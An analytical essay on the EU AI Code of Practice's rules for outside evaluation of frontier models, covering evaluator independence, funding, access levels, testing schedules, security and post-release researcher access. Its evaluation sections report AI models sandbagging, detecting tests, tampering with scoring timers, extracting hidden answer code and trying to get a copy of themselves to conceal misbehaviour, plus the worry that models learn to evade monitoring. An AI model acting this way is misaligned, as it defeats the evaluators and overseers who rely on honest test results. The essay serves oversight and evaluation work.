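The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November announces an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluation, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a provider's models, staff and documents over an extended period. It treats the criteria discussed in July as a baseline. Possible topics include what further qualifications embedded evaluators need, how to credit work that confidentiality agreements keep out of public view, and whether public qualification tiers would help. Another is who could grade evaluators, possibly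 the AI Office. The workshop may also cover cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators, which would limit how close an evaluator can get to one company.

### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

Many of the best-known evaluators are non-profits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Commercial firms also take part. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues for accredited assessors and asks who audits the AI auditors, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance. Governments have testing institutes too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, and published its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July 2026. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators "crucial" to trusted adoption of advanced AI.

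Philanthropy has paid for much of the independent work. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes this money as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund. If the fund replaced the provider's €3.6 million in the example and ten companies contributed equally, the provider's share of the firm's income would fall from 45 per cent to 4.5 per cent, which could make a large difference to the firm under the Code. However, the proposal would have the Frontier Model Forum start the fund, and the Forum's members are the companies under evaluation, so someone else would have to decide who receives the money. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* (2026) recommends that no single funder be essential to an evaluator and that companies hold no seats on its board.

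Other proposals would also take some or all of the choice of evaluator away from providers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that companies either test their own models or select the vendors who do, and proposes a clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding. Soder and Oueslati asked the AI Office to accredit members of its network, and called on the AI Office and member states to support new evaluators through grants and competitions. The network's membership rules show that it does not yet work as an accreditation scheme.

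### The evaluators' own standard and its gaps

Evaluators have begun to write their own standards. Transluce's *Governance* page describes the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, as a network of third-party evaluators. In December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio were early adopters.

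In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum added terms for embedded evaluation in its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluating organisation or have other significant commercial business with it. The evaluator should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings, and its funding should be secure even if those findings embarrass the company. These terms are more specific than the Code's and would exclude the security firm because of its other work for the provider, so nobody would have to decide what share of income amounts to dependence. The more than 100 signatories include the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, and the co-director of a university centre on technology and brain development.

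Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, challenges the forum's own independence, arguing that its twelve member organisations have close ties to the AI industry through donors and through staff who move between the two. Bak-Coleman also argues that many of them grew on money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in risks from AI. If two evaluators rely on the same few foundations, hiring the second may add less independence than it seems to, although shared donors do not show that any particular result is wrong.

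AEF-1 also has gaps, according to Bak-Coleman (2026) in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. Its checklist has a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the provider or a direct competitor, which leaves out people who have just left or are about to join. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR could still answer "No". Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures, so METR appears to have been open about the talks. But disclosing them didn't remove the evaluator's reason to please a possible employer; it only warned the reader. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the 48 months before an article's submission as relevant.

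Like the Code's definition, AEF-1 bars control by the provider but does not expressly bar control by a competitor. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic, a direct rival, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and an investor's stake need not affect the work. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. Under the Code, the only question would be whether Goodfire's conflict-of-interest policy was "suitable".

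An evaluator may also soften a report to keep its access to future models, because the provider decides whom to invite next time. Even an unpaid evaluator could feel this pressure, and it is hard to address with any checklist. Rotating evaluators would remove some of it, as would having a body other than the provider assign them.

### Whether strict criteria would leave too few

Strict criteria could reduce outside testing, because a provider that searches early and finds no suitable evaluator is exempt from using one, and each organisation excluded makes that outcome more likely. If a strict reading left no eligible evaluator for biological weapons, only the provider would test for that risk, and the public would have less independent evidence than a slightly compromised evaluator could have supplied.

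Nobody knows how many evaluators would qualify, but a rough calculation shows where shortages are likely. Suppose ten providers each release two models a year that are not exempt for any of the four specified risks. They would need 80 outside evaluations. If 20 organisations shared these equally, each would do four, which seems manageable, but evaluators specialise. If only three organisations could test for CBRN risk, each would have to do almost seven evaluations a year. The Code considers 20 business days adequate for an evaluation in most cases. At that rate, one team would spend more than half the year testing, not counting time for contracts, preparation or reports. Demand from elsewhere will add to this. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits.

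Soder and Oueslati expect firm demand to attract new evaluators. They point out that the EU required yearly outside scrutiny of large online platforms when few organisations could yet provide it. Their argument is persuasive over a period of several years, but it is less useful to a provider that needs a team with biological expertise and secure systems next month.

The number of evaluators a rule excludes also depends on whether it applies to individuals or to whole organisations. Banning every organisation with foundation money from AI investors might exclude much of the field, but requiring individuals to step aside while they discuss a job with the provider would exclude almost nobody. Bak-Coleman describes a compromise in American heart medicine, where experts with ties to a competing manufacturer may discuss a guideline but may not vote on the relevant recommendations. An evaluator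 could similarly let a specialist with a conflict of interest help build the tests but leave the conclusions to colleagues.

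## Setting the access, information and time for testing before release

Once a provider has chosen an evaluator, the two must agree on what the evaluator will receive. Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, outside evaluators are to receive "adequate access, information, time, and other resources", with the details set out in Appendix 3.4. Appendix 3.4 also covers the provider's own testers, so the Code sets no lower standard for outside evaluators. What counts as adequate depends on the risk and the kind of test.

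### Why weak access makes a model look safer

A test can show that a model is able to carry out an attack, but a failure under the test's conditions does not rule out that ability. The model may have refused, run out of time or lacked a tool that a real attacker would have given it. Evaluators call the work of removing such obstacles elicitation.

Under Appendix 3.2, evaluations must use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art. These techniques must minimise the risk that testers fail to bring out an ability the model has, or that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately underperforming ("sandbagging"). At a minimum, testers must match the skills of the people who might misuse the model and the way the provider expects customers to use it. If the provider of Birch, the invented coding model, plans to sell it with a web browser attached, a test without a browser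 would not meet this requirement.

Suppose the non-profit from the earlier example wins the contract and runs Birch on the 200 practice networks under four sets of conditions.

| Conditions | Networks broken into | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Public version, one attempt | 12 | 6% |
| Helpful-only version, one attempt | 74 | 37% |
| Helpful-only version, better tools and a longer time limit, one attempt | 96 | 48% |
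| As above, counting a success in any of five attempts | 124 | 62% |

The public version makes Birch look like a poor hacker, but the highest score may also be misleading. Counting any success in five attempts makes sense for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but it exaggerates the danger from an attacker who would be exposed by the first failure. Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists results over five attempts and flexible limits on output length among the techniques that companies have reported.

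Poor access can also lead an evaluator to accept a score that is too high. This can happen when a model has seen the test questions in training, or cheats, and the evaluator lacks the information needed to notice.

### What each kind of access reveals

**The version with the fewest safeguards** shows what someone could do after getting round the model's refusals. Anthropic tested how well a helpful-only variant of Claude Opus 5.5 could plan and run a covert influence campaign. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that the variant was more capable than the earlier Claude Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Claude Mythos 5.1. The evaluator also needs the normal version, because Appendix 3.3 requires evaluations to assess how well the safeguards work, including against people trying to break them.

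**Chains of thought** help an evaluator tell why a model failed. The final answer can look the same whether the model could not work out the next step, refused, or recognized the test and held back, but the reasoning may show which of these happened.

**Logits** are the scores a model gives to every possible next word or word fragment before it picks one. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who collects 1,000 answers has a 37 per cent chance of never seeing it. With the logits, the evaluator can calculate the probability of that word directly. This works less well for a long attack plan, which the model could phrase in many different ways.

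**Activations** are the numbers inside the model while it processes a text. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that evaluators can use them to look for internal patterns associated with lying or honesty, and perhaps to identify sandbagging. Such patterns are evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes, although they can mislead too.

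**Gradients** measure how the model's output would change if its input or parameters changed slightly. An evaluator can use them to search systematically for inputs that defeat the safeguards, instead of guessing. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, also relies on gradients and can bring back abilities that safety training has hidden. Appendix 3.2 names fine-tuning as an elicitation technique, but Appendix 3.4 doesn't mention it in its list of access, so an evaluator who wants to fine-tune should ask for it explicitly. The provider can offer fine-tuning without sharing gradients by running the training itself on the evaluator's examples.

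Appendix 3.4 also lists information:

- The system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, can show whether the model failed to answer a dangerous question because it lacked the knowledge or because its instructions forbade an answer.
- Relevant training data can suggest which dangerous subjects the model has studied. It also lets the evaluator check whether the test questions were in it.
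- The provider's test sets show whether its own tests were hard enough and what they left out.
- Past results let the evaluator look for contradictions and spend its time on weak points.

Summaries are less useful than the underlying material because evaluators can't check them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, drew on a draft of an internal review and on answers to more than two dozen of the reviewers' questions. With this information, the reviewers could challenge the report's reasoning as well as its conclusions.

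Computing budgets can limit a test as much as missing access does. Running 200 tasks five times each makes 1,000 runs. If each run needs 300 requests to the model and the provider allows ten requests a minute, the test takes almost 21 days of continuous running. If the evaluator found a bug in the last week, there would be no time to start again. Appendix 3.4 calls for budgets that allow long runs, parallel runs and re-runs. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts access and tokens (units of model use) from companies but no payment for its evaluations.

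The appendix also provides for engineering support, partly to find software bugs and refusals that lower the score artificially. If the command line had crashed in 30 of the 200 networks and the evaluator had counted these as failures, Birch's 74 successes would have given a score of 37 per cent, rather than about 44 per cent over the 170 networks that worked. Someone has to read the records of individual runs to notice such problems.

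### What "as appropriate" leaves open

The Code does not guarantee all of this. Providers promise adequate access, "including, as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought "and/or other technical details". The words "as appropriate" let a provider argue that a particular test needs none of the internals. The list omits the model's parameters, often called weights, so an evaluator who demands a copy can point only to the word "adequate". The Commission has wider powers when it tests a model itself.

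It is less clear whether "as appropriate" also qualifies access to the version with the fewest safeguards, which comes at the end of the same sentence. Even if it does, a provider would struggle to justify withholding a helpful-only version from a test for dangerous capabilities. Measure 3.5 gives researchers such versions after release, and Charnock and colleagues infer from this that evaluators probably need them before release too, because the security risks and costs are similar. However, the Code adds "if it exists", so it does not clearly require a provider without a helpful-only version to make one.

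Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" in the glossary as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, "whether through best practices, the state of the art", or something more innovative, so it doesn't depend only on the provider's preference. Best practice means what providers of these models accept as the best available methods, and the state of the art goes beyond it. One of the recitals recognises that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If best practice were always enough, providers could keep the standard low by all giving evaluators little access, information and time.

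Appendix 3.2 gives evaluators a stronger argument. Outside evaluators must conduct their tests "pursuant to this Appendix 3", which includes the duty to use state-of-the-art elicitation. If an evaluator can show that such elicitation requires fine-tuning for a certain risk, access without fine-tuning is hard to call adequate. Evaluators are likely to get more access by making this case for each item before signing the contract than by asking for everything on the list.

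### A scale for access

Charnock and colleagues proposed a more precise vocabulary in January 2026, which distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time. Model access can be black-box (sending inputs and reading outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought), grey-box (some view of the internals, or the ability to fine-tune) or white-box (full access to activations, gradients and logits, with more freedom to fine-tune). They combine the three aspects into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and match each level to one of the standards in the Code's definition of "appropriate".

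| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box queries, earlier versions from training, helpful-only version, chain of thought, option to switch off safety filters | Fine-tuning, probabilities of output words, control over how the model picks words, responses of safety filters | Full activations, gradients and logits, custom fine-tuning methods, direct access to safety filters |
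| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, statements about internal results, details of safeguards | Tool settings, detailed description of internal evaluation methods | Detailed breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
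| Might suit | Minor updates, low systemic risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

Evaluators often received less than AL1. They usually had black-box access, limited information that they often couldn't verify, and days rather than weeks to test. External evaluators had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Government institutes have sometimes received more. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with details such as known vulnerabilities. At the time, no company appeared to have given external evaluators more than 20 business days, and no external evaluator had piloted white-box testing on a closed model.

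Charnock and colleagues regard AL1 as the minimum under the Code and conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for companies today. Providers can choose different levels for different aspects and models, but one kind of access can't always replace another. For example, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave may be very hard to find from outside, even with the whole training dataset. An evaluator with only a few days can't make much use of hundreds of pages of internal documents.

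The scale is useful for negotiating a contract, but AL1 seems too low as a general minimum. The recital on appropriate measures often calls for the state of the art, which the paper matches to AL2. AL1 is also meant for minor updates and models with low systemic risk, many of which will be exempt from outside evaluation anyway as similarly safe or safer models. The models that do need outside evaluation will more often be those with a significant jump in capability, for which the paper suggests AL2. The paper acknowledges that the Code is open to interpretation and that current practice could be judged only from public information.

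### What METR received in 2025 and 2026

METR stated the limits of its work when it evaluated OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, before the Code existed. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the evaluation took 15 days and covered earlier checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. OpenAI shared part of its internal results and helped METR interpret them. METR found that o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1 per cent of task attempts. In one task, which was to speed up a computation, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by altering the timer.

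METR saw no sign of deliberate underperformance in o3's outputs, but warned that outputs would not necessarily reveal it. Detecting it reliably would probably require analysing the model's internal reasoning. METR also held that outsiders can give only limited assurances about safety if a model is tested only after its training is complete.

Access to reasoning improved soon afterwards. In August 2025, an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, it again relied partly on reasoning traces and on OpenAI's assertions, including about pressures during training.

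In June 2026, METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5 using API access and a small amount of additional information from Anthropic (METR, 2026). It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities because it had too few tasks that were hard enough, a problem that longer access alone would not have solved.

By September METR was relying more on company information, and its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 drew primarily on Anthropic's own evidence and earlier trends, with tests as a supplement (METR, 2026). For Claude Opus 5.5 later that month, METR again had ten business days of API access, which it used for five tasks (METR, 2026). It had meanwhile received two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of them "railfree" (METR, 2026), which presumably means without the usual guardrails.

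| Model | Access | Time | Information from the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | Earlier checkpoints | 15 days | Part of the internal results, help with interpretation |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Final checkpoint, "railfree" version, raw chain of thought | Not stated | Guide to setting up the model, updated answers to a questionnaire |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | API with visible reasoning | 10 business days | Scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, interview with a staff member |

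Ten business days are two calendar weeks, so the testing time had hardly changed since o3, although METR could now see more of the reasoning and of the companies' internal evidence. The extra information helps an evaluator but also makes it more dependent on the company's honesty. METR can't independently confirm 212 benchmark scores in two weeks. It could check a random sample if the provider supplied the test sets and records, which is a good reason to ask for those as well as the scores.

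The two weeks alone do not show that Anthropic fell short of the Code. The Code's 20 business days are only an example, and they cover designing, debugging and analysing a test as well as running it. An evaluator with ready-made tasks could use the model for ten business days and spend another ten on analysis. METR also described its work on both models as preliminary, and other outsiders may have tested them for longer.

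Deeper access arrangements have begun to supplement these short tests. METR's (2026) observations on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 23 September, relied on API access and some information from Anthropic. When METR published them in November, it referred readers to a newer assessment that drew on much more internal information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw chains of thought. METR designed that exercise to be repeated periodically, independently of releases, so it could complement a test before release but would not necessarily replace one.

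### When a model suspects a test

A model that detects that it is being tested can behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide an ability. An evaluator who sees only the model's outputs may be unable to tell whether it would behave the same way outside the test. The model's written reasoning can reveal the difference, provided it reflects what is actually guiding the model's behaviour.

METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. The model also cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

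METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon" depended heavily on how it scored the model's cheating. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement, and the second is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. An evaluator who missed the cheating would have reported the higher figure, which is more than 20 times the lower one. METR's experience with GPT-5 suggests that reading a model's reasoning helps evaluators notice cheating.

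Access to a model's reasoning is only useful if training has not taught the model to disguise it. If a provider penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may still cheat but stop mentioning it. METR therefore welcomed OpenAI's practice of not training against the chain of thought. Evaluators should ask whether a provider follows this practice before they rely on the model's reasoning.

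Even then, a clean record could mean that a model has become better at avoiding detection. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If future models showed far fewer such problems, METR would worry that they had learned to evade monitoring. METR thinks a traditional evaluation before release cannot check for this, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

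### A calendar for an invented release

Suppose Birch's provider plans to release it on Monday 6 September 2027 and has no evaluator yet. Ignoring public holidays, a realistic schedule would start 15 weeks before that date.

| Dates in 2027 | Step | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May to 18 June | Public call for evaluators | 20 business days |
| 21 June to 2 July | Checks on expertise, independence and security; choice of evaluator | 10 business days |
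| 5 to 16 July | Contract, accounts, handover of information, any background checks | 10 business days |
| 19 July to 13 August | Testing and analysis | 20 business days |
| 16 to 27 August | Written report and correction of factual errors | 10 business days |
| 30 August to 3 September | Decision on whether the risk is acceptable; completion of the Model Report | 5 business days |
| 6 September | Release | |

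Only the two periods of 20 business days come from the Code, which gives them as examples. The other lengths are guesses that a provider could shorten or extend. But the provider must receive the evaluator's findings before it decides on the release, because the Model Report must explain whether and how they informed that decision.

The schedule leaves no time to deal with a bad result. If the evaluator finds on 11 August that Birch exceeds the provider's limit for cyber risk, the provider has to add safeguards and assess the risk again before it can release the model. If that adds three weeks, the release would move from 6 September to 27 September. A provider that has already announced the earlier date will be tempted to dispute the finding, so it would be wiser to announce a date only after the tests.

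The model may also change while the evaluator is testing it. Charnock and colleagues warn that the released version could differ too much from the one the evaluator tested. The provider could give the evaluator an early checkpoint in July to design and debug the tests, and the release candidate for the final runs. If the provider trains the model further on 9 August, the evaluator should repeat at least the tests with the most worrying results. A contract could require the provider to report any further training and extend the deadline accordingly.

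A standing agreement with several evaluators would save most of the first eight weeks, because the provider would not need a public call. Outside testing can also run alongside internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) notes that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Six weeks is enough for 20 business days of outside testing and two weeks of reporting, if the evaluator starts on the same day as the provider's staff.

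Some tests need more than 20 days. Under Appendix 3.4, the time for testing depends on the risk and the novelty of the method, so an evaluator who has to invent a test has a good argument for a longer period.

### Security objections and the answers to them

Companies have reason to be careful about giving evaluators deep access. Charnock and colleagues describe how an evaluator could use the probabilities of output words to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture. Access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reconstruct some of the model's parameters. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to carry out a cyberattack, and someone could steal an honest evaluator's notes on defeating safeguards. People who test models for several companies may also unintentionally pass technical knowledge between them.

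Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, Signatories are to consider the security risks of deeper access and protect the evaluation accordingly. Appendix 4 adds measures for unreleased parameters, such as encryption, a register of every device that stores them, and limits on who can access them. Employees and contractors who might gain access to the parameters are subject to background checks, and Appendix 3.5 expressly keeps this rule in place when outsiders test a model. An evaluator who wants deep access should therefore allow time for the checks.

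Some security measures can interfere with the test. Appendix 4.3 suggests limiting the rate of outputs so that nobody can extract the parameters through the interface, while Appendix 3.2 suggests adapting rate limits so that evaluators can bring out the model's abilities. A provider can follow both suggestions by giving the evaluator a separate, closely monitored account with a higher limit. It should not apply the public limit to the evaluator, because the 1,000 runs in the example would then take up most of the testing period.

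Most of the protection comes from keeping the parameters on the provider's machines. An API can return activations or fine-tune the model without giving the evaluator a copy. The evaluator can also work on the provider's premises or on hardware the provider supplies. Measure 3.5 lists these options for researchers after release, and Appendix 3.4 does not prevent their use before release. Charnock and colleagues add measures used in other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, records of who opened which file, and confidentiality agreements. More advanced tools, such as secure enclaves that protect both sides' secrets during a computation, still need to become more efficient and easier to use.

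These measures are better at preventing the theft of a model than at controlling what people remember. An expert who has learned how to defeat a safety filter keeps that knowledge after the tests end, and only trust, screening and the contract protect against its misuse. The provider can also watch the tests more easily when they run on its own machines, although the Code limits what the provider may store or analyse without permission.

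The security objection is much weaker for some items than for others. Sharing a system prompt reveals nothing about the parameters, and a provider can keep control of a helpful-only version by offering it through an API. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 as a whole unlikely to pose significant security risks. The case for full white-box access is more evenly balanced, because the dangers are greatest there and the evidence that it uncovers more problems comes mainly from models whose parameters anyone can download. A provider could reasonably begin with a small white-box trial on its own premises, covering the risk where failing to detect a model's ability would do the most harm.

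A provider that intends to publish a model's parameters has little justification for withholding them from a trustworthy evaluator a few weeks before release. After release, attackers will be able to fine-tune the model on their own computers, beyond the provider's control, and Appendix 3.2 requires the test to match what attackers could do.

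## Giving outside researchers access after release

A model's risks can change once it is on the market, as users find new ways around its safeguards and businesses connect it to tools that nobody tried before release. Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, Signatories commit to monitoring their released models for such changes, and one paragraph of the measure commits them to giving outside researchers free access. Earlier rules did not guarantee such access. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that the AI Act required red teaming and risk assessments without specifying minimum conditions, and that neither the United Kingdom nor the United States mandated any external access.

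If outside researchers show, for example, that the tests before release badly underestimated a model's hacking ability, the provider may have to update its Model Report and redo the affected parts of its risk assessment.

Measure 3.5 also mentions bug bounties, public leaderboards and support for academic studies, but only as examples of monitoring methods. Access for evaluators is a firm commitment, so a provider can't offer a bug bounty instead.

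### What the provider must open

For each systemic risk, the text in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter promises "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators "adequate free access" to three things:

- the released version of the model that is most capable in relation to that risk;
- that version's chain of thought, if available;
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards against the risk, such as a helpful-only version if one exists, with its chain of thought where available.

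Which version is most capable can depend on the risk. If Birch's provider sells one version as a chatbot and another that controls a command line, researchers studying cyber offence should get the second, while the chatbot might be better for studying manipulation. The promise does not cover models that a company uses only internally, however capable they are.

Providers that hide the chain of thought from customers could use the words "if available" as a loophole. The more natural reading is that the provider must share the chain of thought whenever the model produces one. If the words meant "available to the public", this part of the promise would give researchers nothing they didn't already have.

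The list is shorter than the one for testing before release. Measure 3.5 does not mention activations, gradients or logits, or refer to Appendix 3.4, in which providers commit to giving evaluators information, time and engineering support. A researcher who needs any of these after release has to argue that access without them is not "adequate".

"Free" presumably means free of charge. Suppose a full test of Birch takes 1,000 runs, at a public price of €4 each. A researcher given €1,000 of credit would have to stop after 250 runs. The provider would have given free access, but it would struggle to call it adequate for this test.

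Providers can give access through an API, on their own premises, on hardware they supply, or by publishing the model's parameters for download. The text adds "including transport" to access on the premises, which probably means that the provider pays for travel. Publishing the parameters largely opens the released version to everyone and lets researchers read the chain of thought on their own machines, though they may need expensive computers to run the model. It doesn't give them a helpful-only version, but researchers with the parameters can often train the refusals away themselves.

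The only exemption is for a model that is similarly safe or safer, and it applies separately to each risk. Birch was exempt for CBRN but not for cyber offence, so its provider would have to give cyber researchers access to it but could refer biologists to Alder, the reference model. Unlike Appendix 3.5, Measure 3.5 does not exempt a provider that searched for evaluators and failed to find any. Small firms may ask the AI Office for help under this measure too.

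### How many researchers, and which ones

The provider must publish "suitable criteria for assessing applications". The Code's definition of independence applies to applicants and covers individuals as well as organisations. Measure 3.5 does not repeat the qualifications required of pre-release evaluators, so a provider could admit a doctoral student who has never run a formal evaluation.

The Code sets no deadline for answering applications and does not entitle rejected applicants to reasons or an appeal. It also gives no figure for "an adequate number". A provider that gave only two researchers access to a model with millions of users would have trouble defending that number, but it is unclear whether 20 would be enough.

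The number of evaluators, the criteria and the security measures may all differ between the three kinds of access. For cyber offence, Birch's provider might publish these terms:

| Access | Places | What applicants need | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released version | 60 | Independence and a research plan | Ordinary API account with free use |
| Chain of thought | 20 | Also a published evaluation, or a supervisor who has one | Logged access; no use of the reasoning to train other models |
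| Helpful-only version | 5 | Also experience of cyber evaluation and secure systems | Isolated computer supplied by the provider |

This flexibility is the Code's compromise between people who want many researchers to study these models and people who want only a few to test the models' most dangerous abilities.

### The argument over broad access

Broad access makes it more likely that someone will find a problem. Suppose each researcher has a 2 per cent chance of finding a particular dangerous flaw. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is about 10 per cent with five researchers and about 87 per cent with a hundred. The gain would be smaller if they all used the same methods, which is a reason to admit people from different fields and countries. The human rights organisation WITNESS argues in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), its assessment of the final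 text, that accountability should never rely solely on internal expertise, and it regrets the lack of a more robust requirement for third-party evaluation.

Some risks are hard to study before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of how it follows the Code, suggests that monitoring after release may address harmful manipulation better than model evaluations before it. If that is right, outside researchers can best study manipulation once the model is in use, and restricting their access then would leave most of the evidence with the company.

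The same arithmetic also supports restricting access. If each person with a helpful-only version had a 1 per cent chance per year of leaking dangerous material or losing control of the account, the yearly risk of at least one such incident would be about 5 per cent with five people and about 63 per cent with a hundred. A single leak could be enough to help an attacker. Companies also have reason to protect the chain of thought. xAI (2026) lists large-scale extraction of reasoning traces among the threats it defends against, because a rival can train on them and reproduce advanced capabilities with far less computation.

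Outside testing can go wrong. Anthropic imposed security requirements on outside evaluators when it resumed such testing in 2026, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. This is a vendor's blog post, so it is a weak source.

How much risk each extra researcher adds depends on what the public can already do. Anyone can buy the released version, so giving 60 researchers free use of it adds almost no risk. The risk of sharing the helpful-only version depends on how well the released version's safeguards work. If an amateur can get round them in an afternoon, the helpful-only version is hardly more dangerous than the released one, and withholding it mainly prevents researchers from learning about it. If the safeguards hold against skilled attackers, the helpful-only version may be far more dangerous than anything researchers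 can buy. A provider that claims excellent safeguards therefore has a better argument for restricting the helpful-only version, but it should also be more willing to let many people attack the released one.

The tiers fit this reasoning well. Their weakness is that the provider decides how many people to admit to each tier, and could admit only five people to all three. For the helpful-only version, the provider could let other researchers submit tests for those five to run, which would widen participation without giving more people access.

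### What providers may do with the results

Researchers who use a provider's API may also expose their work to the provider. Signatories may access, store or analyse the results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and may not train on the inputs or outputs without the evaluator's express permission. Evaluators engaged before release have stronger protection, because the provider needs their permission to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their test runs.

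Earlier terms gave companies more freedom. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), for safety researchers who wanted to test forthcoming models such as o3-mini, let the company stop providing access and review prompts and completions to enforce the terms. A Signatory would have trouble reconciling Measure 3.5 with reading evaluators' prompts only to look for breaches of its commercial terms.

### The five conditions of the non-retaliation clause

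Signatories promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against the evaluators for testing or for publishing their findings. Legal retaliation would include a lawsuit or the threat of one, and technical retaliation would include closing or slowing down an account. The promise holds as long as the evaluators meet five conditions.

Researchers must not intentionally disrupt the model's availability unless the provider has expressly permitted it. Without that permission, a researcher who floods the service to see whether it fails breaks this condition, but one whose faulty script accidentally slows the service by sending 50,000 requests overnight does not.

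Evaluators must also not intentionally access, modify or use sensitive or confidential user data in violation of EU law. If a model unexpectedly repeats a stranger's medical history, the evaluator can keep what is necessary to show the fault, but must not share it and must delete it as soon as the law allows.

Public safety is the hardest condition to apply. Evaluators lose their protection if they intentionally use their access in a way that seriously endangers the public. Asking Birch to attack a practice network on an isolated computer doesn't pose that risk, but directing it at a hospital does. In biology, evaluators test whether a model can produce correct instructions for a weapon, and those instructions are dangerous as soon as they exist. The condition can't sensibly forbid asking for them, because the Code gives evaluators helpful-only versions for that purpose. An evaluator who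 then made the substance or left the instructions on a shared server could well lose protection. It is less clear whether the word "intentionally" protects someone who meant to run an experiment but misjudged its danger, so evaluators should agree in writing on the riskier experiments.

Evaluators also lose the protection if they use their findings to threaten the provider, its users or others who build on the model, for example by demanding €50,000 not to publish. They can still announce a publication date under a policy agreed beforehand, because the Code expressly excludes this from what counts as coercion.

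Finally, evaluators must follow the provider's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. The Code limits how long that procedure can delay publication, normally to 30 business days, but the provider sets the other terms. The provider could require a particular form or a level of detail that takes weeks to prepare. A procedure meant for security flaws may also suit other findings poorly. For example, it is debatable whether a model's tendency to flatter lonely teenagers into staying online counts as a "vulnerability".

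Under a literal reading, an evaluator who breaks any one condition loses all protection. One who reported a flaw through the wrong channel could be sued over months of otherwise careful testing. The chapter has to be interpreted in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, so the evaluator could reply that punishing a trivial mistake so severely would work against that aim.

The clause also leaves out less direct kinds of pressure. A provider could refuse a critical researcher access to its next model, withdraw funding for other work or complain to the researcher's university, and none of these is clearly "legal or technical". The Code uses broader wording for a company's own workers. One of Measure 8.3's examples of a healthy risk culture is not retaliating "in any form", including through indirect detrimental action, against workers who inform the authorities about systemic risks. A court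 or regulator could infer that the narrower wording for evaluators was deliberate.

### Three invented cases

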